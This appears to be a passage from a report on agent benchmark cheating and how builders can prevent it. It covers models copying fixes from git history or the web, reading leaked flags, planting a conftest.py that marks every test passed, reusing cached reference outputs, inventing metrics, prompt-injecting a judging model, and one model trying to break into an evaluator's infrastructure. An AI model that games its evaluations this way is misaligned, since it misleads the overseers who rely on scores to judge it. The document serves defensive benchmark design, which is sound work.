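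**Finding a flag by an unplanned route.** A capture-the-flag contest asks the agent to break into something, so unauthorised access can't be the criterion for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues instead look at where a command runs. An agent that sends the target server an attack containing "cat /flag", a command that prints the flag file, is doing the task, but one that runs the same command in its own container is looking for a leaked answer.

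An attack on the right target through a weakness the builder never planned is harder to judge. It counts as a success if the claim is that the agent can break into systems of this kind, but not if the claim is that it can exploit a particular vulnerability. In NIST's version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of publicly known vulnerabilities, GPT-4o was supposed to use a known flaw to send a server into an infinite loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and it got credit because the verifier only checked that the server was down.

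Shao and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary. The harness gave the empty submission a perfect score, even though its own validity check had marked it invalid. Only the builder is to blame, and they could have found the fault by running an agent that does nothing.

Shao and colleagues' definition is the most useful for deciding what to subtract from a score, because it covers all five cases without anyone having to guess what the agent was thinking. But it depends on stating the skill clearly, as the flag example shows.

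### The objection that finding shortcuts is a skill

An agent that finds a leaked answer has been resourceful, so one might think it deserves the credit. AISI gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but it arguably resembled real hacking more than many contest puzzles do.

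Finding shortcuts may well be a skill, but it is not the skill a hacking benchmark is meant to measure, and anyone reporting the score has to make that clear. Readers of a hacking score usually want to know how the agent would do against a new target with no published solution. In the Dreadnode study, agents that were given no warning passed five of the 23 challenges a total of 40 times, and all 40 passes involved cheating. On another challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a server's access filter. It then searched for a write-up, learned that an extra slash in the address would bypass the filter, and passed. That search would not have helped against a system nobody had written about.

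A benchmark with accidental leaks is also a poor test of how well an agent finds shortcuts. Nobody knows how many tasks have one or how well hidden they are, so a low score could mean that the agent is unresourceful or that the benchmark is well built. Anyone who wants to measure this skill should plant the shortcuts deliberately, as BAITBENCH does, and report the result separately. Including it in the main score penalises models that follow the intent of their instructions, as NIST points out.

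Looking up existing solutions is sometimes part of what a benchmark is meant to measure. A company that wants known bugs fixed has no reason to forbid it, and real attackers use published attack code. In such cases the benchmark's builder can allow searching and label the score as obtained with search, perhaps alongside a score from the same tasks without internet access.

### Writing the rules down

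NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that task instructions state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". NIST found that its own instructions had not done this. It had never told agents not to search for Cybench solutions, though it intended to enforce that rule. On CVE-Bench, its instruction to use only the information provided was stricter than it intended, because it thought it reasonable for agents to download the target's source code, as human researchers do.

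The new CVE-Bench rules let the agent download and inspect the source code but not look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Under these rules, an attempt also fails if the agent achieves the required result without using the specified vulnerability. Clearer rules reduced false alarms when NIST later searched the trajectories for cheating.

An instruction for SWE-bench Verified that matches the earlier interpretation statement might read:

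> You may use the code, documentation, tests and history in this repository, and you may write your own tests. Do not look up later versions of the project, the published fix or discussions of it. Do not look for the hidden tests, change how tests run or report results, or write code that works only on particular test inputs. An attempt that gains credit in any of these ways counts as a failure.

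The builder should publish the instruction and the network settings with the benchmark. NIST had to read other evaluators' posted trajectories to discover that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access.

### What happened when Dreadnode told agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. The agents had a shell, Python and web search. In the baseline condition, their instructions didn't mention cheating. A standard warning told them to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files. A severe warning said the evaluators were monitoring them, listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

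Each model tried each challenge once under each condition, which gave 1,518 trajectories. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers audited them for cheating. The researchers then dropped one model's 23 runs under the standard warning, because it had mostly quit without doing anything. The overall pass rates for the two warnings below follow from the study's counts:

| | No warning | Standard warning | Severe warning |
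|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| All passes | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passes without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Number of passes with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Attempts with web cheating | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts that probed the test infrastructure | 15 | 29 | 20 |

Warnings had almost no downside and raised the share of challenges solved without cheating, but they didn't eliminate cheating. Without a warning, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and under the severe warning, eight still had at least one pass that involved cheating. In one of those runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and noted that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it read the solution and used it.

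The 15-point difference between 41.5% and 26.1% overstates how much cheating added to the baseline score. Some agents cheated on challenges they could have solved, and others may have solved the challenge themselves after a fruitless search, which also counts as cheating. Among the 21 models with results in both conditions, the overall baseline pass rate was 42.4%, and the pass rate without cheating under the standard warning was 36.0%. This suggests that cheating inflated the baseline score by about six points, if the warning changed nothing except the cheating.

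One concern was that warnings could backfire. Kouremetis (2026), in a blog post also called *Every Model Cheats*, wrote that four models cheated more under some warnings. The full paper treats these increases as noise. The largest was for Gemini 3 Flash, which cheated on seven challenges without a warning and 16 with the standard one. However, its sessions with that warning were unusually long, and the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Even when no cheating was involved, a model's result on a challenge changed between conditions 18.9% of the time. The researchers therefore advise against interpreting a difference of four challenges or fewer for a single model.

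The evidence that agents switched from web search to probing the infrastructure is also weaker than it first appears. Web cheating fell by 84%, while probing rose only from 15 attempts to 20 under the severe warning. Probing rose to 29 attempts under the standard warning, largely because of Google's two models, which made 12 of them. However, seven models that had not probed at baseline did so under the severe warning. They may have learned where to look because the warning named the forbidden files, though the study can't show that. It is safer to conclude that warnings did much less to stop probing than to stop searching.

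Instructions may have a different effect on other benchmarks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no one can pass honestly, where stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests what agents do when nobody mentions cheating and an honest solution exists. Thirteen models processed data, analyzed logs, sped up programs and reconstructed datasets from several files, all without internet access. They did the tasks singly or in chains of up to seven, where later tasks needed the results of earlier ones. A grader outside the container checked the results, and a separate program searched the logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

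In one task, o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. It found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers from there in two steps, while a legitimate solution took about eight. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task legitimately.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero was reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore a plausible cause of R1-Zero's higher rate, although other parts of the later training differed too.

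Every model had a higher exploit rate on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts. R1-Zero reached 22.3%, and the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Each of the Claude increases is too small to mean much on its own. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore only weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploit episodes where the model's reasoning was readable, and the models often justified the exploit as efficient. One considered changing the number of iterations in a speed test because this was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". A model that reasons this way is acting deliberately but may not class the exploit as cheating, which is another reason not to make a score depend on intent.

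Thaman then blocked the shortcuts by removing unnecessary files, protecting the grading code, checking each step and varying intermediate outputs. Exploit rates fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the exploits had evidently added few correct results. Thaman didn't test warnings, so this isn't a direct comparison with Dreadnode's approach. The agents also had no internet access, which ruled out the most common form of cheating in Dreadnode's study, and the newest models tested date from late 2025. Still, the result shows that a builder can remove most exploits without making the tasks harder to solve honestly.

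### What a prohibition does to the construct

When the instructions forbid something the agent can still do, the score depends on compliance as well as skill. Suppose two agents can each solve 40 of 100 tasks without searching for solutions, and the instructions forbid searching. One agent obeys and scores 40. The other searches whenever it is stuck, finds half the remaining answers and scores 70, even though it is no more skilled than the first.

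Enforcing the rule doesn't fully separate the two. If the evaluators fail every attempt that involved a forbidden search, the disobedient agent drops to 40, which is correct. But if it searches at the start of a third of all tasks, whether or not it needs help, it also loses credit for a third of the tasks it could have solved without searching, and scores about 27.

Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.8 in the Dreadnode study. Without a warning, it passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only eight of them without cheating. With the standard warning, it solved 20 without cheating. If all the unwarned attempts that involved cheating had been marked as failures, it would have scored 35%, although it could evidently solve most of the challenges.

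For some purposes, it is reasonable to measure whether an agent both solves the task and follows the rules. An employer who needs work done within certain rules has no use for a solution that breaks them. A safety team that wants to know how much harm a model could do needs a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the model's willingness to obey, because a criminal won't ask the model to follow the rules. That team needs rule-breaking reported separately, much as Thaman reports correctness and exploits.

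A prohibition can also discourage legitimate work. Dreadnode's severe warning forbade reading flag files directly and gave "cat /flag" as an example, but the auditors accepted that command when it was part of an attack on the target server. A cautious agent might have avoided a step the challenge required. The number of challenges that Opus 4.8 solved without cheating fell from 20 under the standard warning to 14 under the severe one, but each warning was tested in only one run, so it's unclear whether the wording caused the drop.

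Closing a shortcut avoids much of this problem. An agent that can't access the published fix can't copy it, so its score doesn't depend on whether it would obey an instruction not to.

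## Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach

A benchmark's builder needs the answer to each task to write the tests and to confirm that the task is solvable. The score goes wrong when the agent can read that answer too. Agents have found answers in all of these places during tests:

| Where the answer is | What the agent does | What a pass then measures | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
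| Later versions in the project's history | Lists every saved version and copies the fix | Searching a repository | Deleting the later versions |
| The accepted fix on the public web | Finds the pull request or a newer release | Looking up a known fix | Cutting off the network |
| A mirror of the benchmark | Finds a page with the hidden tests and the reference solution | Recognising the benchmark | Cutting off the network, or blocking the mirrors if the task needs the web |
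| A reference solution at a public address | Downloads it | Recognising the benchmark | Keeping the file private, or blocking the address |
| Setup scripts and configuration files | Reads the expected answer | Searching a disk | Searching the container for the answer before release |
| Spare copies of the finished code | Copies the missing part back | Searching a disk | Deleting the copies |

### Commits from the future

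Most software projects keep their history with a program called Git, which stores each saved version as a "commit". To prepare a SWE-bench-style task, a harness copies the project and resets its files to the commit before the human fix. The later commits can remain in a hidden folder, .git. An agent can list them with "git log --all", display the fix with "git show", and then type it in or have Git apply it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model doing this on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The model retrieved the fix with "git show", edited the function and checked the result.

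In 2025 a user pointed out on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents could read these future commits. The maintainers then stripped them from the benchmark's images, the templates from which a harness starts its containers. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, the maintainers cleaned the images further in early 2026. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained by reinforcement learning in the uncleaned images tends to get its reward by reading the future commits.

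It is hard to say how much the leak inflated earlier scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits in some attempts, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. In a November 2025 blog post (SWE-bench, 2025), a maintainer checked how many of the leaderboard's submitted patches contained the human fix word for word. The average on SWE-bench Verified was 6.7%, or about 34 of the 500 tasks, and the highest was 13%, leaving out one submission that had apparently included reference solutions by mistake.

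Those figures are only partly reassuring, because an agent could copy a fix, rename a variable and produce no match. Some of the matches were probably innocent, since a short fix can match by chance or from memory.

IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model, gained more from the leak. Its developer, IQuestLab, announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Machine Herald (2026), drawing on a post by researchers at Berkeley, reported that 24.4% of the model's trajectories had used "git log" to copy the answer. IQuestLab had run the test with outdated images, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, and a new run in the official environment gave 76.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the model copied the answer in 122 of them, but the new run had only 26 fewer passes. The model could probably have repaired most of the bugs whose fixes it copied, although the two runs would also have differed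 somewhat by chance.

Repairing the official images does not fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Cursor was also using images from before the repair. Later, SWE-bench Pro's public containers also turned out to include future commits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this inflated the affected models' pass rates by up to 6.9%.

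### The fix on the public web

An agent with internet access can copy the answer without the repository's history. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol handled a request for a module to manage user accounts on network switches, written for the automation tool Ansible. Ansible's maintainers had accepted such a module years earlier. The model searched GitHub, found the pull request, fetched the commit and wrote the finished file into its own copy of the project. Checksums confirmed that the two files were identical.

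Newer agents seem more likely to look up existing fixes. Jain had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, Opus had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost verbatim. In another 9%, it had taken the fix from the repository's history. CAISI's 2025 logs cover 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and only two passes came from looking up newer code, both by o3. The benchmarks and prompts differed, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the existing fix. Even so, a gap that large suggests that a leak can do little harm until newer models start to use it.

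Sometimes the environment prompts the agent to look for an existing answer. One task in Cursor's tests concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The container also had a newer version of jq without the bug, so the agent's attempt to reproduce the problem failed. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug, which pushed it towards looking for the fix.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, measured how much such copying raises scores. One frontier model had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The copying therefore added at most about 114 passes, or 16 percentage points on 731 tasks. The true figure may be lower, since any rerun loses some passes by chance. Cursor measured a similar drop for Opus 4.8, about 14 points, when it closed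 off both the web and the history.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a September 2026 paper by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, suggests how large that chance element is. They blocked code-hosting sites, hid test files and revised 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that, with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers in both directions, so the leaks probably account for most of the 186. Some of those attempts may instead have failed because the model lost access to legitimate material on the blocked sites, such as documentation.

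### Answers in the benchmark's own files

Some agents find answers in copies of the benchmark's own materials rather than in the project a task was taken from. One agent in Cursor's tests came across a mirror of SWE-bench that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests checked for.

Terminal-Bench keeps its reference solutions in a public repository, so outsiders can check that the tasks are fair, but agents can also download the answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an audit of a new open model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with eight attempts at each of the 89 tasks. The model passed 500 times, and a judging model flagged 24 of those passes, all on ten tasks, as reward hacking. In four of the flagged passes, the agent had downloaded the reference solution and tests. In eight, it had read the expected answer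 in plain text in the scripts that set up or generated the task. In another five, it had relied on correct results visible in files that the task provided.

CAISI made a similar mistake with Cybench. It had accidentally left a solution string in a task's configuration file, and agents found it.

When the answer is code, copies of it can remain elsewhere in the environment. *Maco-RL* describes a model that restored a missing function from a folder of build files in one environment and recovered the target code from a second source directory in another. The developers then deleted build files, installed copies of the project and duplicate source directories, along with the history that revealed answers.

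An earlier version of the code may also contain the answer. SWE-smith, a set of training tasks, was made by inserting bugs into working code. *Avalon-M1* (2026) explains that each bug was left as an uncommitted change in Git, so "git diff" showed it and "git checkout" undid it. Deleting later commits would not prevent this. The same report found that 60 training environments were sending some form of the reference answer back to the model, most often in feedback messages. One environment listed the name and result of every hidden test after each failed submission.

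A builder can catch many of these leaks by searching every file in the finished container for the answer before release. The search should look for the exact string if the answer is a flag or a number, and for distinctive lines from the human-written fix if it is code. The builder should run the same search on everything the harness shows the agent, including error messages.

### Cybench and BrowseComp

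Cybench's challenges come from real hacking competitions, and contestants often post write-ups afterwards. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 downloaded such write-ups, searched them for "HTB", the prefix of that competition's flags, and submitted the flag it found. CAISI identified three such passes by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by other models, but warns that its search may have missed some. The later Dreadnode study found far more web cheating on the same benchmark.

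An evaluator can run Cybench without the web, because the agent needs only the target system. BrowseComp requires web access because it tests how well an agent finds obscure facts online. In a BrowseComp case reported by Anthropic and summarised by Abdelnabi and colleagues, agents began to recognise that they were being tested after processing about 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), and searched for the benchmark's own specification. Identifying the test is impressive, but an answer found this way is little evidence of how well the agent would find a fact that nobody had put in an answer key.

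The builder can block the pages known to hold BrowseComp's answers, but new copies may appear. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest adding "canaries", hidden random values that an agent has no legitimate reason to read. If an agent reproduces one, it has accessed material that was off limits, and the evaluator should not trust its score. Canaries detect this access but don't prevent it. They also work only in files the builder controls, so an agent's use of a copy without the canary would go unnoticed.

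### Closing the routes

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found both of the main leaks when it set up SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. Its agents had an unrestricted command line, and the original setup reset the files to the old version without removing the later history. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes three changes:

1. **Rebuild the history.** Before the agent starts, the setup moves the .git folder to an obscure location and creates a new history with a single commit, which holds the starting code. The agent can still use Git to keep track of its own edits.
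2. **Restore the history for scoring.** The test script puts the original folder back once the agent has finished. Some projects need it, for example because their build tools read the version number from the history.
3. **Block the source of the fixes.** When the container starts, a script makes five GitHub addresses unreachable.

CAIS warns that more powerful models may find ways around these changes. Its fix leaves the old history on the same disk and the rest of the web open. Cursor's stricter version removes the original history until scoring and blocks all network access except to approved package registries, the sites from which programmers install libraries.

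Denying access by default is safer than blocking particular sites, because nobody can list every site that holds a copy of a popular project. Dan and colleagues set the strictest limits, allowing the agent's container to reach only the model's address while the agent was working. The container had internet access during setup, and again during scoring because some tasks download files then. They also switched off the web tools that some scaffolds run outside the container, because the container's network restrictions don't apply there. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's address, and the system blocked it.

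A weaker approach is to filter the agent's commands. During the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents whose repositories had lost their links to GitHub tried to reconnect them or download the history again. The developers blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), manual inspection showed that this had effectively eliminated the exploits. Unlike a network restriction, however, the filter works only if the agent writes the address in a form the filter recognises.

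Evaluators usually leave the network on to allow package installation, but in CAISI's tests o3 used a package manager to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair. A list of approved registries therefore has to exclude later releases of the project under test. Installing everything in advance is simpler. The research group Epoch AI does this and runs its containers without network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Sixteen of the 500 tasks don't run reliably on Epoch's systems, some because their tests need the network, so Epoch leaves them out.

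The builder should then try to reach the internet from inside the container, since a setting may not do what its name suggests. Willison (2026) described evaluation runs in which models reached outside systems, sometimes after being told in the prompt that they had no internet access.

### Tasks without a published answer

The alternative to hiding answers is to use tasks whose answers were never public. Cursor prefers its own CursorBench, built from non-public code, because agents can then use their tools as they would in real work. But outsiders can't inspect those tasks for faults, which matters because OpenAI found many in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

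SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continuously collect fresh bugs from public projects, which limits how many answers a model could have memorised. But a task of this kind needs an accepted fix and its tests, so by the time the task enters the benchmark, the answer is usually on GitHub, where an agent with a browser can find it.

Builders can also write new requirements for existing public code. *SWE-Journey* starts from a real pull request and adds requests that no maintainer received. For one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add new controls for the axis labels in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. It looked up related Matplotlib code online and used it as a reference. The same model had copied the Ansible module whole, but this task had no finished answer to copy, and the model's search looked much like ordinary programming.

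### What sealing leaves out

Blocking web access removes documentation and other people's bug reports along with the fix. Reducing the repository's history to one commit also removes the old commits that programmers read to learn why a line of code exists. The score then measures the agent's ability to repair software from the code alone, which is a narrower skill than most readers associate with "software engineering".

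Epoch AI avoids part of this drawback by deleting only the commits made after the original bug report. The agent can still read the earlier commits, as the interpretation statement for SWE-bench Verified allows. This is closer to real work than a one-commit history, but it is easier to get wrong. The maintainers of SWE-bench also meant to keep only the earlier history in their images, but the fixes remained there. A builder who keeps the earlier history should check that no later commit remains anywhere in the folder.

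Keeping the history also makes cheating harder to spot. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "git log" and "git grep" among the signs that an agent is searching a repository for a future fix, but programmers also use those commands in ordinary work. If the later commits are removed, an auditor can largely ignore their use.

Strong agents seem to lose few passes on current coding benchmarks when the test environment is sealed. With the network closed, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and each task was solved by at least one of the systems tested. The tasks evidently don't require the web, although some of the answers may have come from memory because the fixes predate the models. But the same result means the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent does research. Two agents could tie on it even if one is much better at finding and understanding documentation.

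Open web access belongs in the task when finding information is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure, as in BrowseComp. It also does little harm when the web has helpful material but no finished answer, as with private code or the new requirements in *SWE-Journey*. It does the most harm when the benchmark is meant to measure bug repair and the bugs come from public projects.

A company with private code will normally let its agent use the web, which has documentation but no fixes for the company's own bugs. A benchmark with private tasks and web access comes closest to that situation. The next best choice is public tasks in a sealed container, which blocks access to the published fixes but also to the documentation.

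## Keeping the agent away from the scoring

An agent that can't find the answer to a task may still be able to change how the verifier scores its attempt. In security engineering, a "trust boundary" separates the parts of a system that an outsider could have altered from the parts that are safe to rely on. In an agent benchmark, everything the agent could have changed during the attempt is untrusted, including its files, the programs it installed or left running, and any text it printed. The verifier has to use some of this material to score the agent's work, but the software that tests the work and the record of the result should be out of the agent's reach.

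### How a patch can change SWE-bench's test results

SWE-bench hides the new tests from the agent, but Wang and colleagues showed that an agent could pass almost every task without seeing them or repairing anything. Take a task from a project that runs its tests with PyTest, a common testing program for Python:

1. The harness starts a container with the old code and applies the agent's patch, which can add new files as well as change existing ones.
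2. The harness restores the test files that came with the human fix, so an agent gains nothing by editing those.
3. The harness leaves all other files as they are, including any that the agent added.
4. PyTest starts in the same container. It automatically loads a file named conftest.py from the project's main folder, if there is one. Programmers use this file to customise how tests run.
5. If the agent added a conftest.py, that file can make PyTest record every test as passed, whatever actually happened.
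6. The harness reads PyTest's output, finds passes for all the FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests, and gives the task a 1.

The file needs only nine lines. Wang and colleagues wrote it themselves to demonstrate the flaw, so it doesn't show that agents have inflated SWE-bench scores this way.

A harness could delete any conftest.py that the agent adds and restore the project's own. That would stop this exploit, but a patch could still interfere with PyTest from an ordinary source file, because the tests have to run the agent's code and they run it in the same process as PyTest. Wang and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Verified against their exploit, attacked it again, and still succeeded. They concluded that such benchmarks need a redesign.

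A safer design would decide whether the tests pass outside the process that runs the agent's code. For the kernS task, a scoring program could send the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a second process running the patched SymPy, get an expression back as text and do the comparison itself. The patched code could still return a wrong answer, but couldn't mark it as correct. However, somebody would have to rewrite the tests, because a project's own tests usually call its functions directly and inspect the results in memory. SWE-bench would then be somewhat less realistic, since part of its appeal is that it uses the tests the maintainers wrote.

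### A reference result left in memory

KernelBench checks a kernel by comparing its output with that of a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports that a kernel could pass this check by reusing the reference program's output. The harness ran the reference program first, and its output stayed in the graphics chip's memory after the program had finished with it. When the kernel under test allocated memory for its own output, it could receive the same block, with the correct numbers still in it. A kernel that did no arithmetic could therefore pass the check and run extremely fast.

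A kernel could also pass this way by accident, if a bug keeps it from writing its output. To prevent this, the developers ran the kernel under test before the reference program. That works for a single comparison, but if the harness repeats the test on the same inputs, the previous round's answer may still be in memory.

When the agent's code shares a process with the reference program, it can also tamper with that program. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to attack verifiers so that other models could repair them. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the kernel's, so slowing the reference program raises the score as much as speeding up the kernel does. One attacking model found the reference program in memory and made it do useless arithmetic before each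 timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers can also replace the clock function with one that always returns zero. Running the kernel and the reference program in separate processes, with the clock outside the kernel's process, prevents these attacks.

### Timing a saved answer

Speed tests usually begin with a few untimed warm-up runs, because a program's first run is often slow for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. In the caching example from Shao and colleagues, where the task was to write a fast load-balancing routine, the harness used the same inputs for three warm-up runs and the timed run. As a result, it measured only how long the program took to look up a saved answer.

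Shao and colleagues constructed that case to test their auditing method, but agents have done much the same thing unprompted. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, describes agents that computed a result during the correctness check and saved it for the timed runs.

The obvious remedy is to use new inputs for the timed runs and check those outputs too, but a saved answer can still occasionally pass. Kernels round differently, so a verifier has to accept small differences from the reference output. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that during training, some saved outputs fell within that tolerance even though they belonged to different inputs.

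New test inputs also have to cover cases that the original inputs missed. One KernelBench task asks for a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the original test inputs were all positive, so the correct output was always identical to the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 solution that returned the input unchanged when the input had the size used in the test, and ran a genuine kernel for any other size. Drawing new positive numbers would not have exposed this shortcut.

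*SOL-ExecBench* checks correctness on several sets of random inputs and clears the chip's cache before every timed run. It also moves the data to a slightly different memory address each time, because a kernel could otherwise use the address to look up a saved answer.

### Text that steers a judging model

Some verifiers use a language model to judge answers that a program can't easily compare with a key. WebArena does this for part of its scoring. Wang and colleagues found that it inserts the agent's answer directly into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends, which allows an exploit known as prompt injection. In their example, the answer doesn't address the task but states that the agent has satisfied the request, that the marking criteria require a verdict of "correct", and that the judge should ignore any instructions to the contrary.

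Whether such an answer succeeds depends on the judging model. Wang and colleagues rate this type of flaw as less severe than a shared environment, but it is harder to remove, because a judge moved to another machine still has to read the answer.

They recommend clearly marking off the agent's text, removing anything in it that resembles an instruction, and requiring the judge to fill in fixed fields. They also suggest having the judge assess specific claims and checking its verdicts against ordinary rules where possible. Each measure has limits. Fixed fields prevent the harness from misreading the verdict, but a judge misled by the answer can still enter "correct". Removing instructions would damage a legitimate answer if the task was to write instructions. It is safer to check everything possible with ordinary code and leave only the rest to the judge.

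### Does seeing the scoring function encourage exploits?

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of mostly software tasks, it did so in only 0.7% of its runs. This may be because agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench.

There is some evidence that keeping the agent away from the scoring matters. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model in five steps. It read the program that checked submissions and saw that the program only looked for a model file and three performance figures. It then made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file. The submission passed the visible checks, but a hidden recalculation exposed it.

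Zhong and colleagues found that reading the verifier's code also helps a model think of new exploits. Attackers that could read the code slowed down the reference program twice, while those that couldn't never did so in 49 attempts. The researchers don't report how many attempts the first group made, so the rates can't be compared.

But RE-Bench tasks are also long and open-ended, and the agent's goal is to get the best score it can, whereas many HCAST tasks are short and have a definite solution. Difficulty alone can affect how often agents exploit a task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games, each at five levels of difficulty, with the same planted shortcuts available at every level. Most models used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder.

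A project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the RE-Bench task of speeding up a training program. According to a judging model, o3 exploited the task in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a one-line warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three out of ten. With so few runs the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop suggests that how often an agent cheats depends on more than what it can see.

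*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that METR's rates apply to particular tasks and scaffolds and don't isolate causes. To measure the effect of seeing the scoring function, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with the function visible in some runs and hidden in others. Visibility probably explains part of the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST, but METR's figures can't show how much.

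Hiding the scoring function is a weak defence. When Zhong and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to cheat on a KernelBench task without showing it the verifier, it succeeded in 76% of 49 attempts. The model may have known KernelBench's public code from training, but that would be true of many benchmarks. Hiding the function also makes optimisation tasks harder, because the agent needs to know what counts as better. A builder can instead give the agent a practice scorer with different data and keep the official one where the agent can't access it.

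### Rules for separating the agent from the scoring

In Thaman's benchmark, the grader outside the container reads only one output folder and recomputes the expected results on hidden data. The same approach leads to six rules for other benchmarks, some of which take substantial resources to follow.

Scoring should run on a separate machine, or at least in a new container the agent has never used. An agent may leave altered programs or running processes in its own container, and the verifier would inherit them. In FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent and the verifier ran one after the other in the same container, and the harness read the final score from a file. The agent could write a winning score to that file in advance, and the harness would use it if the scoring script stopped early. A second machine requires extra computing time and a second copy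 of the software to maintain.

Some tasks don't fit this arrangement because the result is the state of the agent's own machine. If the task is to set up a web server, a separate verifier can send requests to the server over the network. But in one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times, and Zhong and colleagues point out that the result looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the container. The builder would have to redesign the test environment or drop the task.

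The harness should copy only the output that the task requires to the scoring machine, so that no other files from the agent's environment can interfere with scoring. This is easy when the output is a table of results. For a bug repair, the benchmark's builder has to decide in advance which files a good solution might change. Accepting only edits to existing source files would keep out a planted conftest.py, but would also reject a legitimate repair that needed a new module or a configuration change.

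Everything else should come from a clean copy, including the tests, their configuration and the installed libraries. The harness should also clear saved data and stop leftover processes between tasks. SWE-bench restores only selected test files, which shows why a partial reset is not enough. A full reset takes time and can delete things a legitimate solution needs, such as a library the agent installed, so the instructions should list what will be kept.

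The verifier should accept results only in a fixed format and treat them as data, not code. AgentBench, which tests agents on several kinds of task, ran some of the agent's database answers as Python code. Wang and colleagues showed that one such answer could replace the comparison routine and make every later answer pass. In the *CUDA-L1* training runs, models returned an object that looked like a finished result but did the calculation only when the verifier inspected it, after timing had ended. The developers then required an ordinary array with its contents already in memory. Under a strict format, correct work can fail over a misplaced bracket, which is irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense. Builders should therefore let agents check their formatting before they submit.

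Using fresh inputs for each measurement prevents an agent from reusing saved answers, but the benchmark's builder then needs a reliable way to compute the correct output for every new input. This is simple for sorting numbers and much harder for most bug repairs. Changing the inputs also adds noise to the timings, so the harness has to run more trials. Clearing the cache before every run may make the test less realistic, because a program in regular use often benefits from cached data.

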